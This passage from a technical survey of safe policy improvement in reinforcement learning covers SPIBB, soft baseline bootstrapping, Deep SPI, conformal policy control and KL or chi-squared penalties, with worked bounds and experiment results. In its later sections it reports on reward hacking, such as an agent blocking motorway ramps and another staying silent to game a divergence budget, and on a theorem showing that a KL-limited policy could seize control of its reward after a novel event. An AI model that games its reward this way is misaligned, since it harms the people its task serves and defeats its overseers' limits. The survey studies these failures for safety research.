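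The factor in front converts an error in the probabilities into an error in the return. A wrong prediction about the next state can shift the estimated return by an amount proportional to V_max, and 1/(1 − γ), which is 20 when γ = 0.95, adds up such errors over the discounted future. The 4 is the product of two factors of 2. One is needed because the model's estimates may be wrong for both the new policy and the baseline. The other comes from a proof step that Laroche and colleagues suspect is looser than necessary, though they have not proved a tighter version.

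The term in square brackets is the new policy's advantage over the baseline in the fitted model. It reduces the slack, and it is never negative because SPIBB can always return the baseline. The user learns the size of this advantage only after running the algorithm.

The formula doesn't include the counts of rare pairs. The new policy and the baseline take rare actions with the same probabilities, so the proof can treat a stretch of rare actions as part of the outcome of the well-sampled action before it. The log shows how such stretches turn out if the baseline produced it, which is why the theorem requires a log from the baseline policy.

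### The threshold that theory demands

Suppose first that an analyst wants to optimise freely in the fitted model, so that every pair must be well sampled. The required count is

N = 8V_max² / (ζ²(1 − γ)²) × ln(2SA·2^S/δ).

With 25 states, 4 actions, γ = 0.95, returns of at most 1, ζ = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the fraction is 8/(0.01 × 0.0025) = 320,000 and the logarithm is about 25.6, so N is about 8.2 million. The 100 state-action pairs then require about 820 million logged steps if the log covers them evenly, and more if it doesn't.

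SPIBB needs this kind of coverage only for the pairs it changes, but its threshold N is four times as high, at about 32.8 million. The main term of its bound has a 4 where the bound for free optimisation has a 2, and N grows with the square of that number. This calculation leaves out the bracket, which nobody knows in advance. Halving the slack ζ quadruples N, while cutting the failure probability δ from 0.05 to 0.001 raises it by only about 15%.

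Laroche and colleagues used thresholds such as N = 20 in their gridworld experiments, which makes the first term of the formula about 128. The bracket can't exceed 1, so the guarantee permits a shortfall of at least 127. Returns in that gridworld lie between 0 and 1 and the baseline earns 0.4, so no policy can fall short of it by more than 0.4. Even a policy that never reaches the goal therefore satisfies the guarantee. Ruling out just that policy would take a threshold of about two million, ignoring the bracket.

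A policy that SPIBB computes with N = 20 therefore has no useful certificate, because any other policy would also satisfy the theorem's bound. A user who wants a meaningful certificate can raise N to 32.8 million, but the largest gridworld logs had 10,000 runs, or very roughly 1,800 observations per pair. Every pair would then be rare, and SPIBB would return the baseline. On problems of this kind, the user cannot get a meaningful certificate for a policy that differs from the baseline.

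The evidence for SPIBB at practical thresholds comes from simulations in which the experimenters know the true environment and can calculate each policy's real return. This is useful evidence that the method works, but someone with a single log from a new environment can't repeat the check. The problem has persisted since 2019. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* still describes the threshold as a setting the user typically picks, and calls the number of observations needed for a tight guarantee "prohibitively large".

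### The gridworld experiment

The test environment is a 5 × 5 grid. The agent starts in one corner and receives a reward of 1 when it reaches the opposite corner. Each move has a 75% chance of going in the requested direction, a 10% chance of going to each side and a 5% chance of going in the opposite direction. The baseline's return of 0.4 corresponds to reaching the goal in about 18 steps, and the best possible return of 0.6 corresponds to about 10 steps.

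Laroche and colleagues generated a log of between 10 and 10,000 runs, computed a policy from it with each algorithm and calculated each policy's true return. They did this 100,000 times and report the mean return and the worst-1% average, which is the mean over the 1,000 repetitions with the lowest returns. Each repetition uses a new log, so the worst-1% average measures how well an algorithm does with unlucky logs, not how a single policy does on its unlucky runs.

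SPIBB was compared with four other methods. The first optimises in the fitted model with no allowance for error. The second is the 2015 algorithm of Thomas and his co-authors. The third, a robust method, chooses the policy with the best worst case, without comparing it with the baseline. The fourth subtracts a penalty of κ/√n from the reward of any state-action pair that occurs n times in the log. In theory the third and fourth methods include a final safety test, but that test failed every time, so the reported results omit it.

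| Algorithm | Mean return | Worst-1% average |
|---|---|---|
| Plain optimisation in the model | Above the baseline but far from optimal | Very poor, at times even with large logs |
| 2015 algorithm | Cautious with small logs, slightly better than plain optimisation with large ones | Nearly safe |
| Robust method | Below plain optimisation | Too low to appear on the chart |
| Reward penalty, κ = 0.003 | One of the two best | Below the baseline for small logs |
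| SPIBB | Close behind the two best | Safe, except slightly below the baseline with a low N and 10 runs |
| Relaxed variant of SPIBB | One of the two best | Above the baseline throughout |

Plain optimisation fails because the baseline takes some actions very rarely, so even a large log may contain a state-action pair only once or twice. Suppose the log contains one "down" move from a cell, and that move went up, which had a 5% chance of happening. In the fitted model, "down" from that cell then always leads up. Optimisation favours policies that rely on such errors, because the errors make those policies look better than they are. A larger log contains more pairs seen often but also more pairs seen only once, and the mean return of plain optimisation did not rise steadily as the log grew.

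The robust method has the opposite fault. Its policies stay in the middle of the grid, where plentiful data establish that the outcome is zero, and never head for the goal. The penalty method does the same when κ is 0.004 or more, behaves like plain optimisation when κ is 0.002 or less, and works well only between these values. Its theory prescribes a κ of about 100, more than 30,000 times the best setting, so SPIBB is not the only method with a gap between theory and practice.

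Raising N made SPIBB more conservative. With N = 20, it was safe and still came close to the optimum on large logs. It also stayed fairly safe when the theorem's main condition was violated. When the logs came from a policy that chose actions uniformly at random, SPIBB and its relaxed variant still clearly outperformed the competing methods, but neither was completely safe when N was 10 or less and there were 20 runs or fewer.

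SPIBB also has a version for problems with too many states to count, which uses a neural network to estimate values. The test task was to land a simulated helicopter near a target. No two logged positions are the same, so the method replaces counts with a sum of similarities, in which each logged use of the same action contributes at most 1, and more if its position was closer. With logs of 10,000 steps or more, a standard network did worse than the baseline on average, and its worst 10% of results were as bad as the task allows. The SPIBB version beat the baseline on average with N of 1 or more, and in the worst 10% with N of 8 or more. The theorem covers only finite problems with exact counts, so this version has no guarantee.

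### A better variant without a proof

The relaxed variant in both tables may lower the probability of a rare action but not raise it. It goes through the actions from the highest estimated value to the lowest, giving each rare action its baseline probability, until it reaches a well-sampled action, which gets all the remaining probability. In the worked example, action 4 gets 0.2 and action 3 gets 0.8. Action 1 gets nothing, and the estimated value of the state rises to 3.2.

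This small change invalidates the proof, which relies on both policies taking rare actions equally often. The variant drops action 1 based on eight observations. If those were unlucky and the action is really excellent, the new policy loses the benefit the baseline gets from taking it one time in ten.

In most of the experiments, the variant was nevertheless both better and safer than SPIBB. This is probably because a decent baseline seldom takes bad actions, so the actions that are rare in its log tend to be bad, and dropping them usually helps. The experiment with random logs supports this explanation, since an action's rarity in those logs is unrelated to its quality, and SPIBB did slightly better than the variant.

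### Soft limits and a failed assumption

A threshold treats 19 observations and none alike. Nadjahi, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2019), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping*, replaced it with a budget. In every state s, the new policy must satisfy

Σ e(s, a) × |π(a|s) − π_b(a|s)| ≤ ε,

where the sum runs over the actions a, e(s, a) is an error that shrinks with the square root of the count, and ε is the budget. Changing the probability of a well-sampled action is cheap, and changing that of a rare one is expensive but possible.

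In the worked example, suppose the error is 1 divided by the square root of the count and the budget is 0.1. The faster of the paper's two algorithms takes probability from the action with the lowest estimated value and moves it to the action with the largest gain per unit of error. It first moves all of action 1's probability, 0.1, to action 4, which uses 0.1 × (0.354 + 0.25) = 0.06 of the budget. The remaining 0.04 allows it to move another 0.09 from action 2 to action 4. This raises action 4's probability to 0.39, an increase that SPIBB and its relaxed variant both forbid.

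On randomly generated environments with 50 states and a strong baseline, the soft version beat SPIBB in both the mean and the worst-1% average, and it also did better on the helicopter task. Nadjahi and colleagues presented it as provably safe, citing two theorems. One theorem covers only policies that, according to the fitted model, choose better actions than the baseline in every state. The soft algorithms meet this condition if they stop after one round of improvement, but stopping there made them no safer in practice and left them short of the optimum on large logs.

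The guarantee for the full algorithm therefore depended on the other theorem, which assumes that uncertainty grows slowly along a run. The expected error at the next step must be at most κ times the error at the current step, with κ below 1/γ. Scholl and colleagues showed that this fails in a trivial example where a single action leads from a starting state to one of n end states with equal probability. If the log contains m visits to the start, each end state gets only m/n of them on average, so the average error there is at least √n times as large. With γ = 0.95 the assumption allows a factor of at most 1.05, but two end states already give 1.41. Each branch in a path leaves less data per state, and most realistic problems have branching paths. Scholl and colleagues also tested the randomly generated environments and found no case with a discount factor above 0.6 in which the assumption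 held for all pairs.

They then corrected the theorem about better actions. Their new algorithm scores each action by the average return that followed it in the log, and requires the new policy to score at least as high as the baseline in every state. If the returns behind each average are independent, then with probability at least 1 − δ the new policy's loss is at most εG_max/(1 − γ), where G_max is the largest absolute return.

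The repaired algorithm's guarantee, like SPIBB's, is empty at the settings that perform best. On the random environments, these were δ = 1 and ε = 2. With γ = 0.95, they guarantee a loss of at most 40 × G_max with a probability of at least zero, although no two returns can differ by more than 2 × G_max. The best performer of the whole SPIBB family in these tests was again an algorithm without a proof, a soft version that penalizes raising the probability of an uncertain action but not lowering it.

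### Fewer outcomes per action

Much of the theoretical threshold comes from the term 2^S, which allows for actions that might lead to any state. Wienhöft and colleagues removed it by rewriting the environment as a series of yes-or-no questions. Suppose an action leads to states A, B and C with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The first question is whether the result is A, and the answer is yes with probability 0.5. If the answer is no, the next question is whether the result is B, and the answer is yes with probability 0.6. The chance of B is still 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. The extra steps carry no reward and no discounting, so every policy keeps its return, but each step now has only two outcomes.

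Only the proof uses this rewriting, so the algorithm and the log are unchanged. The logarithm in the threshold becomes ln(8S²A²/δ). A further refinement replaces the general error inequality with an interval computed from the beta distribution, which describes what a series of yes-or-no results implies about the underlying probability. The table gives the resulting SPIBB thresholds, in millions of observations per pair, for four actions and the same γ, V_max, ζ and δ as before.

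| States | Original bound | Two outcomes per step | With beta intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 32.8 | 18.3 | 13.3 |
| 100 | 101 | 21.8 | 16.8 |
| 1,000 | 903 | 27.7 | 22.5 |

The original threshold grows in proportion to the number of states, while the new ones grow only with the logarithm of that number. For large problems the new thresholds are much lower, but they are still in the millions, which Wienhöft and colleagues themselves call infeasible in practice.

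Their experiments therefore start from a hand-picked threshold, compute the slack that the original formula gives for it, and find the lower threshold that gives the same slack under the new bounds. In the gridworld, the version with beta intervals needed about half as much data as standard SPIBB to start improving on the baseline. The performance gain is real, but the slack is meaningless. With δ = 0.05, the first new bound lowers a threshold of 20 to about 11, and the slack remains around 128.

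### Pooling observations that share a cause

Knowledge about the environment can also greatly reduce the data needed. In a slippery grid, for example, the chance of slipping may be the same in every cell. *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure* assumes that the user knows which pairs share the same probabilities, but not what those probabilities are. Its algorithm adds up the counts of such pairs and compares the total with the threshold. In the paper's version of the gridworld, all 100 pairs share one parameter, so with N = 200 a log of 200 steps makes every pair well sampled, while standard SPIBB would need at least 20,000 steps. In experiments on this gridworld and a game of rock-paper-scissors, pooling the counts reduced the data needed by more than a factor of 100.

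Pooling also brings the theoretical threshold closer to what a log might contain. In a 25-state problem where all pairs share one parameter, the beta-interval threshold of 13.3 million applies to the whole log, not to each pair. At about 18 steps a run, that is roughly 740,000 runs, which a busy website could collect but a hospital could not.

The same paper removes some actions before looking at any data, using only the rewards and the knowledge of which transitions are possible. The algorithm deletes an action if its best possible result is worse than the worst possible result of another choice, because no optimal policy would take such an action. In two of the five environments, a taxi problem and a Pac-Man game, this reduced the data requirement by up to two orders of magnitude. It found nothing to delete in the other three. A more exact test, which handles the unknown probabilities algebraically,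 ran for six hours on the gridworld and found no actions it could delete.

Pooling can make the worst results worse, because one unlucky estimate affects every pair that shares it. In three of the five environments, the worst-1% average fell further below the baseline than with standard SPIBB. In rock-paper-scissors, raising the threshold from 200 to 1,000 suppressed these drops and kept most of the reduction in the data needed.

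The paper adds that all the drops stayed within the loss the guarantee permits. With δ = 0.05, that loss is about 2,895 in the taxi problem. In rock-paper-scissors it is about 41 points with N = 200 and 19 with N = 1,000. A game lasts 20 rounds, with one point for a win and minus one for a loss. The opponent favours the move that would have beaten the player's last one, choosing it with probability 0.4 and each of the others with probability 0.3. Any policy's expected score against this opponent is between −0.1 and 0.1 points a round. The expected scores of two policies therefore differ by at most 4 points a game, so no drop in rock-paper-scissors could have exceeded the permitted loss.

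## Limiting how far a new policy may move from a safe one

SPIBB's counts are of little use for a policy that takes screen images or text as input, because the same input almost never occurs twice. Methods for neural networks and language models therefore limit the distance between the new policy and the baseline, which these papers often call the reference or base policy. Two policies that choose similar actions should get similar results, so the baseline's known return or risk gives a bound for the new policy that loosens as the distance between them grows.

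### The bound behind the idea

Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, trace this idea to *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning* by Kakade and Langford (2002). Kakade and Langford consider a new policy that, at each step, follows the baseline π_b with probability 1 − α and another policy π′ with probability α. They prove that

ρ(π_new) − ρ(π_b) ≥ α/(1 − γ) × [A − 2αγε/(1 − γ(1 − α))].

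A is the average advantage of π′ over the states that the baseline visits. The advantage in a state is the return gained by letting π′ choose one action there before going back to the baseline. ε is the largest such gain or loss in any state.

The second term in the brackets allows for the states that A leaves out, because the new policy gradually reaches situations that the baseline rarely reached, and π′ may do badly there. For small α, the gain grows in proportion to α and the allowance in proportion to α², so a small enough step in a good direction always improves on the baseline.

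That step can be very small. With γ = 0.95, A = 0.1 and ε = 1, the bound is positive only for α below about 0.0028, and the α that maximizes it guarantees a gain of 0.00135. Switching entirely to π′ would gain 2 if π′ visited the same states as the baseline.

Papini, Pirotta and Restelli (2019), in *Smoothing Policies and Safe Policy Gradients*, apply the same principle to policies that a learning algorithm adjusts gradually. They choose the size of each adjustment, and the number of trial runs behind it, so that with high probability no policy is worse than the one before. If the first policy is safe, so are the later ones. This assumes that the reward accounts for every kind of danger, which it did not at the hospital that counted only cures.

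### Deep SPI

Delgrange, Avalos and Röpke (2025), in *Deep SPI*, study agents that learn three things at once: a policy, a compressed description of what they observe, and a world model that predicts rewards and next states. Their constraint applies to every action in every state:

2 − C ≤ π′(a|s)/π(a|s) ≤ C, with C between 1 and 2.

With C = 1.1, if the current policy takes an action half the time, the new policy may take it between 45% and 55% of the time. If the current policy takes an action 1% of the time, the new policy may take it at most 1.1% of the time. Actions that the current policy rarely takes are also rare in the data it collects, so the constraint has an effect similar to SPIBB's without any counting.

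The first theorem covers problems with finitely many states and actions. If the first policy gives every action a nonzero probability, and each update picks the policy with the highest average advantage within the limits, then returns never fall, and they converge to the optimum. The theorem assumes exact advantages and an exact search, which neural networks don't provide.

A second result covers a policy improved inside the learned world model M̂. If D is the largest probability ratio between the new policy and the old one, and D is below 1/γ, then

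ρ(π) − ρ(π_b) ≥ [ρ(π, M̂) − ρ(π_b, M̂)] − ζ,

ζ = T × (L_R/γ + K·L_P) × (1/(1/D − γ) + 1/(1 − γ)).

T is the average length of an episode. L_R and L_P are the model's average errors in predicting rewards and next states, measured on data from the old policy. K reflects how sharply values can change between similar states of the model. Unlike the SPIBB threshold, none of these quantities requires every state-action pair to be well sampled.

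The slack is still large in realistic cases. With γ = 0.99, D = 1.005, episodes of 1,000 steps, perfect prediction of next states and an average reward error of 0.001, ζ is about 302. If rewards lie between −1 and 1, the discounted returns of two policies can't differ by more than 200, so the guarantee would hold for any policy.

Deep SPI's practical algorithm does not strictly enforce the constraint. It builds on PPO (proximal policy optimization), a standard training method that clips a probability ratio to remove the incentive to push it outside a chosen range. Deep SPI also subtracts the world model's errors from the advantage, so that the same clipping restrains changes to the compressed description.

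A small maze shows why the description matters. After its first moves, the agent enters the upper corridor with probability 0.8 or the lower one with probability 0.2. At the end of the corridor, moving up earns a large reward in the upper one but causes a much larger loss in the lower one, while moving right is fine in both. PPO learned a description that merged the two end cells, so its best option was always to move right, for a return of about 4.8. Deep SPI kept the cells separate and earned about 8.

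Delgrange and colleagues then compared Deep SPI with PPO and DeepMDP on 57 Atari games with added randomness, using eight runs per game. DeepMDP trains a similar world model but without the clipping. Deep SPI had the best aggregate scores and predicted next states more accurately than DeepMDP. A Deep SPI run took about an hour, compared with 17 minutes for PPO.

These results support the training method more than the guarantee. All three algorithms used the default Atari settings of CleanRL, a public implementation of PPO. These are γ = 0.99 and a clipping range of 10%, whereas the theorem needs ratios within about 1%. The comparison also measured only scores and prediction errors, not how often an update made the policy worse. The second theorem describes improving a policy inside the world model, and a variant that does this had a lower median score than PPO and DeepMDP.

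### How much distance is too much

In most such methods the user tunes the permitted distance, and results can depend heavily on it. Choi, Cho and Hong (2026), in *Is One Step Enough for Offline Policy Improvement?*, measured this on nine simulated locomotion tasks with fixed logs. They started with TD3+BC, which maximises estimated value minus a penalty for departing from the logged actions. A larger T means a weaker penalty. They also divided the same total T among four policies, each anchored to the one before. The table gives mean scores on a scale where a random policy gets about 0 and an expert about 100.

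| T | One step | Four smaller steps |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 1.5 | 66.6 | 69.1 |
| 1.5 to 10 | 41.9 | 79.9 |
| 10 to 40 | 19.3 | 41.4 |

A strong penalty leaves possible improvements unused, while a weak one lets the policy move to actions whose value cannot be established from the log, and the score collapses. Dividing the step into four widened the useful range of penalties but did not prevent the collapse. Choi and colleagues set the boundaries between the ranges after seeing where each curve peaked and fell, which makes the four-step version look better than it is. Moving the anchor was probably not the main reason the four-step version succeeded, because anchoring the later policies to the first one gave about the same average.

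### Conformal Policy Control

Prinster and colleagues replace this tuning with a calculation. The user states a risk limit q, and data from a safe policy determine how far the new policy may go. The method has five steps:

1. Run the safe policy π₀ and record each action with its loss, a number from 0 to B that measures how badly the action broke a constraint. Set some of these records aside for calibration.
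2. Use the rest to train an optimised policy π_t by any method.
3. Define policies between the two by clipping: π^(β)(a|x) is proportional to min(π_t(a|x), β·π₀(a|x)), where x is the situation. A very small β gives back the safe policy, and a very large one gives the optimised policy.
4. Start with the smallest β and work upwards. For each value, use importance weighting to estimate the clipped policy's average loss from the calibration records, and add one imaginary record with the largest possible weight and the worst loss, B. Stop when the estimate first exceeds q, and keep the last β that passed.
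5. To act, use rejection sampling. Draw an action from π_t, accept it with probability min(1, β·π₀/π_t), and draw again if it fails.

Searching from cautious policies to bolder ones helps guard against lucky estimates, because a bold policy can pass only if every more cautious one on the grid has also passed. The 2015 algorithm is limited to a single test because of the same problem with lucky estimates.

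Suppose there are two actions, with π₀ = (0.9, 0.1), π_t = (0.2, 0.8) and β = 2. Clipping gives the first action min(0.2, 1.8) = 0.2 and the second min(0.8, 0.2) = 0.2. These add up to 0.4, so rescaling gives (0.5, 0.5). Rejection sampling produces the same distribution by accepting every draw of the first action from π_t and a quarter of the draws of the second. Because of the rescaling, an action's final probability can be more than β times its probability under the safe policy. Here, the second action becomes five times as likely.

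Suppose the first action breaks the constraint 1% of the time and the second 30%. The safe policy's risk is then 3.9%, the optimised policy's is 24.2%, and the even mixture's is 15.5%. If the limit is 10% and these rates are known exactly, the largest acceptable β is 0.9, which gives the second action a probability of 0.31. With 100 calibration records at the same rates, the imaginary record lowers β to about 0.62 and the probability to 0.24. The true risk is then 7.9%, so the small sample leaves about two percentage points of the permitted risk unused here.

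The method limits risk to a fixed level, q, regardless of the baseline's risk. In the example, risk may rise from 3.9% to 10% with no guarantee of a higher reward. A user who wanted a guarantee relative to the baseline could set q to 3.9%. But the imaginary record would raise even the safe policy's estimated risk to about 4.9%, which is above q, so the method would leave the policy unchanged.

The theorem states that the deployed policy's expected loss is at most

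q + max(q, B − q) × s,

where s measures how much the chosen β changes, in relative terms and on average, when one calibration record replaces another. With q = 0.2, B = 1 and s = 0.05, the bound is 0.24. The theorem takes s as given, so the user needs some other reason to believe that it is small.

The theorem also assumes that the safe policy's true risk is within the limit, that the user can compute each policy's action probabilities, that all the policies give some probability to the same actions, and that the mix of situations stays the same. It holds for exact weights, which require too much computation after several rounds of improvement. Prinster and colleagues instead treat all the past policies as one mixture and estimate the largest weight from samples, so the guarantee for the deployed system is approximate.

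Even with exact weights, the method controls risk only on average. A limit of 10% allows a policy that never breaks the constraint for nine types of patient and always breaks it for the tenth. The average is also taken over possible calibration sets, so an unlucky set can produce a policy whose risk is above the limit. The algorithms of Thomas et al. instead bound the probability of returning a policy that breaks a requirement. This guarantee is stricter, but the algorithms can only accept or reject a finished policy, whereas clipping can make a risky policy usable.

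Prinster and colleagues tested the method on active learning, where a program chooses which records to label next so that a prediction model improves quickly. The three data sets concerned a robot arm, aircraft wing noise and healthcare use. They added an artificial constraint that uncertain records, which are the most informative, were likely to break. With a violation limit of 0.2, the method kept violations at the target while prediction error fell. In some cases the error ended up lower than without any control.

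The second test was a synthetic version of protein design. A small language model proposed sequences of 32 symbols, many of them infeasible, and further training rewarded better proposals. Without control, over 80% of proposals soon became infeasible. The controlled versions stayed within their limits, and those allowed an infeasibility rate above 60% found slightly better sequences than the uncontrolled version, probably because they wasted fewer trials. Such high failure rates are not safe in any ordinary sense, so this result does not show that strict limits can be imposed without finding worse sequences. The paper's medical question-answering test concerns a related method, which sets a threshold for removing doubtful claims from finished answers and does not change a policy.

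### When the safe policy is itself a guess

Training for language models commonly limits distance with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For a new policy π and a baseline π_b it is

KL(π‖π_b) = Σ π(a) ln(π(a)/π_b(a)),

the average log-ratio of the two probabilities over the actions that the new policy takes. The designer subtracts λ times this quantity from the reward. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the policy that maximises the result, which is proportional to π_b(a) × exp(R(a)/λ), where R is the reward.

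The new policy therefore cannot produce an output that the baseline never produces, but it can make a very rare output common. Suppose the baseline gives a certain answer once in a million times, and the reward for that answer is 1 higher than for any other. The new policy gives that answer about 2% of the time with λ = 0.1, and 99.8% of the time with λ = 0.05.

The baseline is usually a model trained to imitate people, and such a model rules out very few actions. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) point out in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that a new policy can be close to the imitation, and the imitation close to the person it imitates, without the new policy being close to the person. Suppose a trusted person never takes some action, and the imitation takes it 1% of the time. The divergence of the person from the imitation is only 0.01. A new policy identical to the imitation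 has zero divergence from it, but infinite divergence from the person, because it sometimes takes the action that the person never takes.

Their main theorem concerns an idealised imitator that considers every computable hypothesis about the trusted policy and gives more weight to simpler ones. Any hypothesis can be altered by adding a clause that switches to maximising reward after some event that has never happened before. The two versions predict the same behaviour until the event happens, so no amount of earlier data can distinguish them. If the clause adds k bits to the description, the altered version's weight stays at least 2^(−k) times the original's. A new policy can then follow the altered version after the event while diverging from the imitator by at most about k bits, however long it runs.

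The clause is short if the event and the reward are simple to describe. More training data helps only by reducing the number of simple events that have not yet occurred, and Cohen and colleagues prove that this happens extremely slowly. If maximal reward comes from something harmful, such as taking control of the reward itself, a limit on total divergence must be very tight to prevent it.

The experiment used Mixtral, an openly available language model, as the baseline. An agent played a teacher in a written conversation, Mixtral played the student, and the reward was how positive the student's replies sounded. The agent had a total divergence budget of 10 or 20 nats (units based on the natural logarithm). It learned to say nothing. The student then tended to say nothing back, and each empty reply counted as neutral, which earned half the maximum reward. The agent used most of its budget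 on the first few silences, after which further silence added almost no divergence. In transcript comparisons judged by GPT-3.5-turbo, the unmodified model beat the 10-nat agent 85% of the time and the 20-nat agent 89% of the time.

A budget of 10 nats corresponds roughly to behaviour that occurs in one conversation in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues think it implausible that even one in 22,000 real transcripts shows a teacher who repeatedly answers with silence, so the agent was probably further from real teachers than from the model of them. This is a judgement, because they couldn't measure the distance to real teachers. The experiment also supports only part of the theory. It shows an agent steering the model into a simple pattern with little divergence from it, but the theorem's harmful policies are simple because they maximise reward, and silence is simple for a different reason.

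In longer conversations with the same total budget, the share of empty replies stayed about the same for the 10-nat agent and rose for the 20-nat agent, even though the average divergence per word was lower. A developer who monitors only that average could miss this effect.

A different measure of distance would not necessarily help. A limit on total variation distance restricts how much probabilities may change, without regard to ratios. Cohen and colleagues prove that under such a limit, only actions that maximise the measured reward become more likely, even when the baseline is the trusted policy itself.

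One proposal is to replace the ordinary imitator with a pessimistic one, which gives each action the lowest probability that any sufficiently plausible hypothesis gives it. If three hypotheses put an action at 0.2, 0.1 and 0, it gets 0. The probabilities then add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the system asks a person for help. With high probability, any policy within a given divergence of this imitator is also within that divergence of the trusted policy. But nobody knew how to compute such an imitator efficiently, so the proposal had not been tested experimentally.

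### When the measured reward is only a proxy

The other weak point is the reward. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) note in *Correlated Proxies* that designers usually choose a measure that works for familiar behaviour. In ordinary traffic, for example, a higher average speed goes with shorter journeys. But an agent that controlled some of the cars and was rewarded for average speed learned to block the motorway's entry ramps. Traffic on the motorway sped up, while drivers on the ramps waited indefinitely.

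They call a measured reward a proxy if it correlates with the true reward over the states and actions that the baseline visits. Reward hacking, in their definition, occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the baseline. Their theorem bounds the true improvement from below:

G ≥ (1/r) × [G_proxy − √((1 − r²) × χ²)].

G is the new policy's gain over the baseline in average true reward, and G_proxy is its gain in average proxy reward. Each gain is measured in standard deviations of that reward under the baseline, and r is the correlation. The chi-squared divergence χ² measures how much the new policy's visits to states and actions differ from the baseline's. The new policy may visit only state-action pairs that the baseline also visits.

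With r = 0.8, a proxy gain of 1 and χ² = 1, the true gain is at least (1 − 0.6)/0.8 = 0.5. If the new policy gets the same proxy gain by moving further, with χ² = 4, the bound falls to −0.25, so the policy could be harmful. A weaker correlation makes a positive bound harder to reach. The proxy gain can never exceed √χ², and with r = 0.5 it must be more than about 87% of that maximum for the bound to be positive.

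This distance compares the situations the policies reach, whereas the KL penalty compares their choices within each situation. In one simulation of diabetes treatment, the proxy overweighted the cost of insulin. A policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step stayed close to the baseline in its choices but took patients far outside the healthy glucose range. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that almost no limit on choices alone can give a general lower bound on true improvement.

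They tested the penalties in five settings. The table gives the median true reward over five training runs, where higher is better.

| Setting | Baseline | No penalty | KL penalty on choices | χ² penalty on visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 |
| Glucose control (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
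| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 |
| Tomato-watering grid | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 |

Without a penalty, the policy ended up worse than the baseline every time. The KL penalty prevented the collapse but gave no real improvement in the pandemic and glucose settings, while the penalty on visits improved on the baseline in all five settings.

These figures use the best penalty weight for each method, judged by true reward. Someone who has only the proxy can't choose the weight that way. The theorem suggests a weight, but computing it requires r, and estimating r requires at least a sample of baseline behaviour scored for true reward. The χ² penalty on visits worked over a wider range of weights, which makes a rough estimate of r more useful.

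For a language model that gives a single answer, limiting its choices is equivalent to limiting the situations it visits, so only the change from KL to χ² matters. The two limits differ when a model holds long conversations or uses tools, because its early choices then affect the situations it encounters later. The theorem also measures improvement over the baseline policy, so if that policy is a learned imitation, a positive bound certifies improvement over the imitation but not over the people it imitates.

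## Improving on a baseline that is weak, unsafe or unknown

A guarantee of improvement has the same form whether the baseline is nearly optimal or barely better than chance. Laroche and colleagues built baselines of nine strengths and ran SPIBB and its competitors with each to see how much the baseline's quality matters in practice.

### Weak baselines and strong ones

They generated environments at random, each with 50 states, four actions per state and four possible next states per action. The only reward is 1 for reaching a goal, which is the state hardest to reach from the start. A number η between 0.1 and 0.9 sets the strength of the baseline:

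ρ(π_b) = η ρ(π*) + (1 − η) ρ(π_rand),

where π* is the optimal policy and π_rand chooses actions uniformly at random. To build a baseline, they started from a policy better than the target. They then repeatedly picked a random state and moved some probability from its best action to another one, until the return had fallen far enough. They rescaled all results so that the baseline scores 0 and the optimal policy scores 1.

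With a poor baseline (η = 0.1), plain optimisation in the fitted model and the reward-penalty method had the best average performance and safety. SPIBB with a threshold of N = 10 was too conservative on small logs because it copied the nearly random baseline wherever data were scarce, which mostly preserved bad choices. It caught up with the other two methods on larger logs.

With a strong baseline (η = 0.9), all these methods had fairly close average results, with SPIBB's relaxed variant first and plain optimisation last. Their worst-1% averages differed more, and only SPIBB and its relaxed variant were safe by that measure. Over all nine baseline strengths, the reward penalty was unsafe with strong baselines or small logs, while the relaxed variant was safe except at η = 0.9 with very low N, where it was slightly unsafe.

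How bad a negative rescaled score is depends on η. A score of −0.5 means the policy falls below the baseline by half the distance between the baseline and the optimum. When η = 0.9, that distance is small and the policy is still 85% of the way from random to optimal, but when η = 0.1, it would be worse than random.

A certificate is also easier to obtain against a weak baseline. Suppose the random policy earns 0.20 and the optimal one 0.60, so the baselines at η = 0.1 and η = 0.9 earn 0.24 and 0.56. A candidate that earns 0.58 beats the first by 0.34 and the second by 0.02. The number of runs that a statistical test needs grows with the inverse square of the gap, so with equal noise the second certificate takes about 290 times as much data as the first. A candidate that earns only 0.30, half the optimum, can also obtain a certificate against the weak baseline. Readers therefore need to know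 the baseline's return to judge how good a policy is when it is certified as "better than the baseline with 95% confidence".

### Actions the baseline seldom takes

Reducing η in this experiment lowers the standard. It also makes the log more varied, because a poor baseline spreads its choices over more actions. Another experiment by Laroche and colleagues helps to separate these two effects. They kept the 5 × 5 gridworld and its baseline, but collected the logs with a policy that chose actions uniformly at random.

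Plain optimisation then became safe with 100 runs, and a larger log no longer sometimes made its results worse. The standard had not changed, so the improvement came from the data. A random policy tries all four actions equally often in each cell, so few cell-action pairs have only one or two observations, which could mislead the optimiser. However, the reward penalty lost its advantage over plain optimisation, and the 2015 algorithm had more difficulty improving on the baseline, probably because its importance weights vary more when the logging policy differs more from the candidate.

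A narrow baseline causes the opposite problem. If it takes an action on 1% of its visits to a state, the action reaches a count of 20 only after about 2,000 visits. If only one run in ten passes through the state, that means about 20,000 runs. Until then, SPIBB keeps the action's probability at 1%, however good the action is. Collecting more data with the same policy is therefore slow, and it doesn't help with actions the baseline never takes.

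Data from a different policy can fill such gaps, but SPIBB's theorem then no longer applies, because it requires a log from the baseline. Laroche and colleagues think this requirement helps in practice mainly because it ensures that the log contains the routes the baseline prefers. SPIBB still worked well with data from a random policy on a 5 × 5 grid, where such a policy covers those routes too. In a large environment, a random policy might never reach the states where a competent baseline spends its time.

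### Unknown baselines

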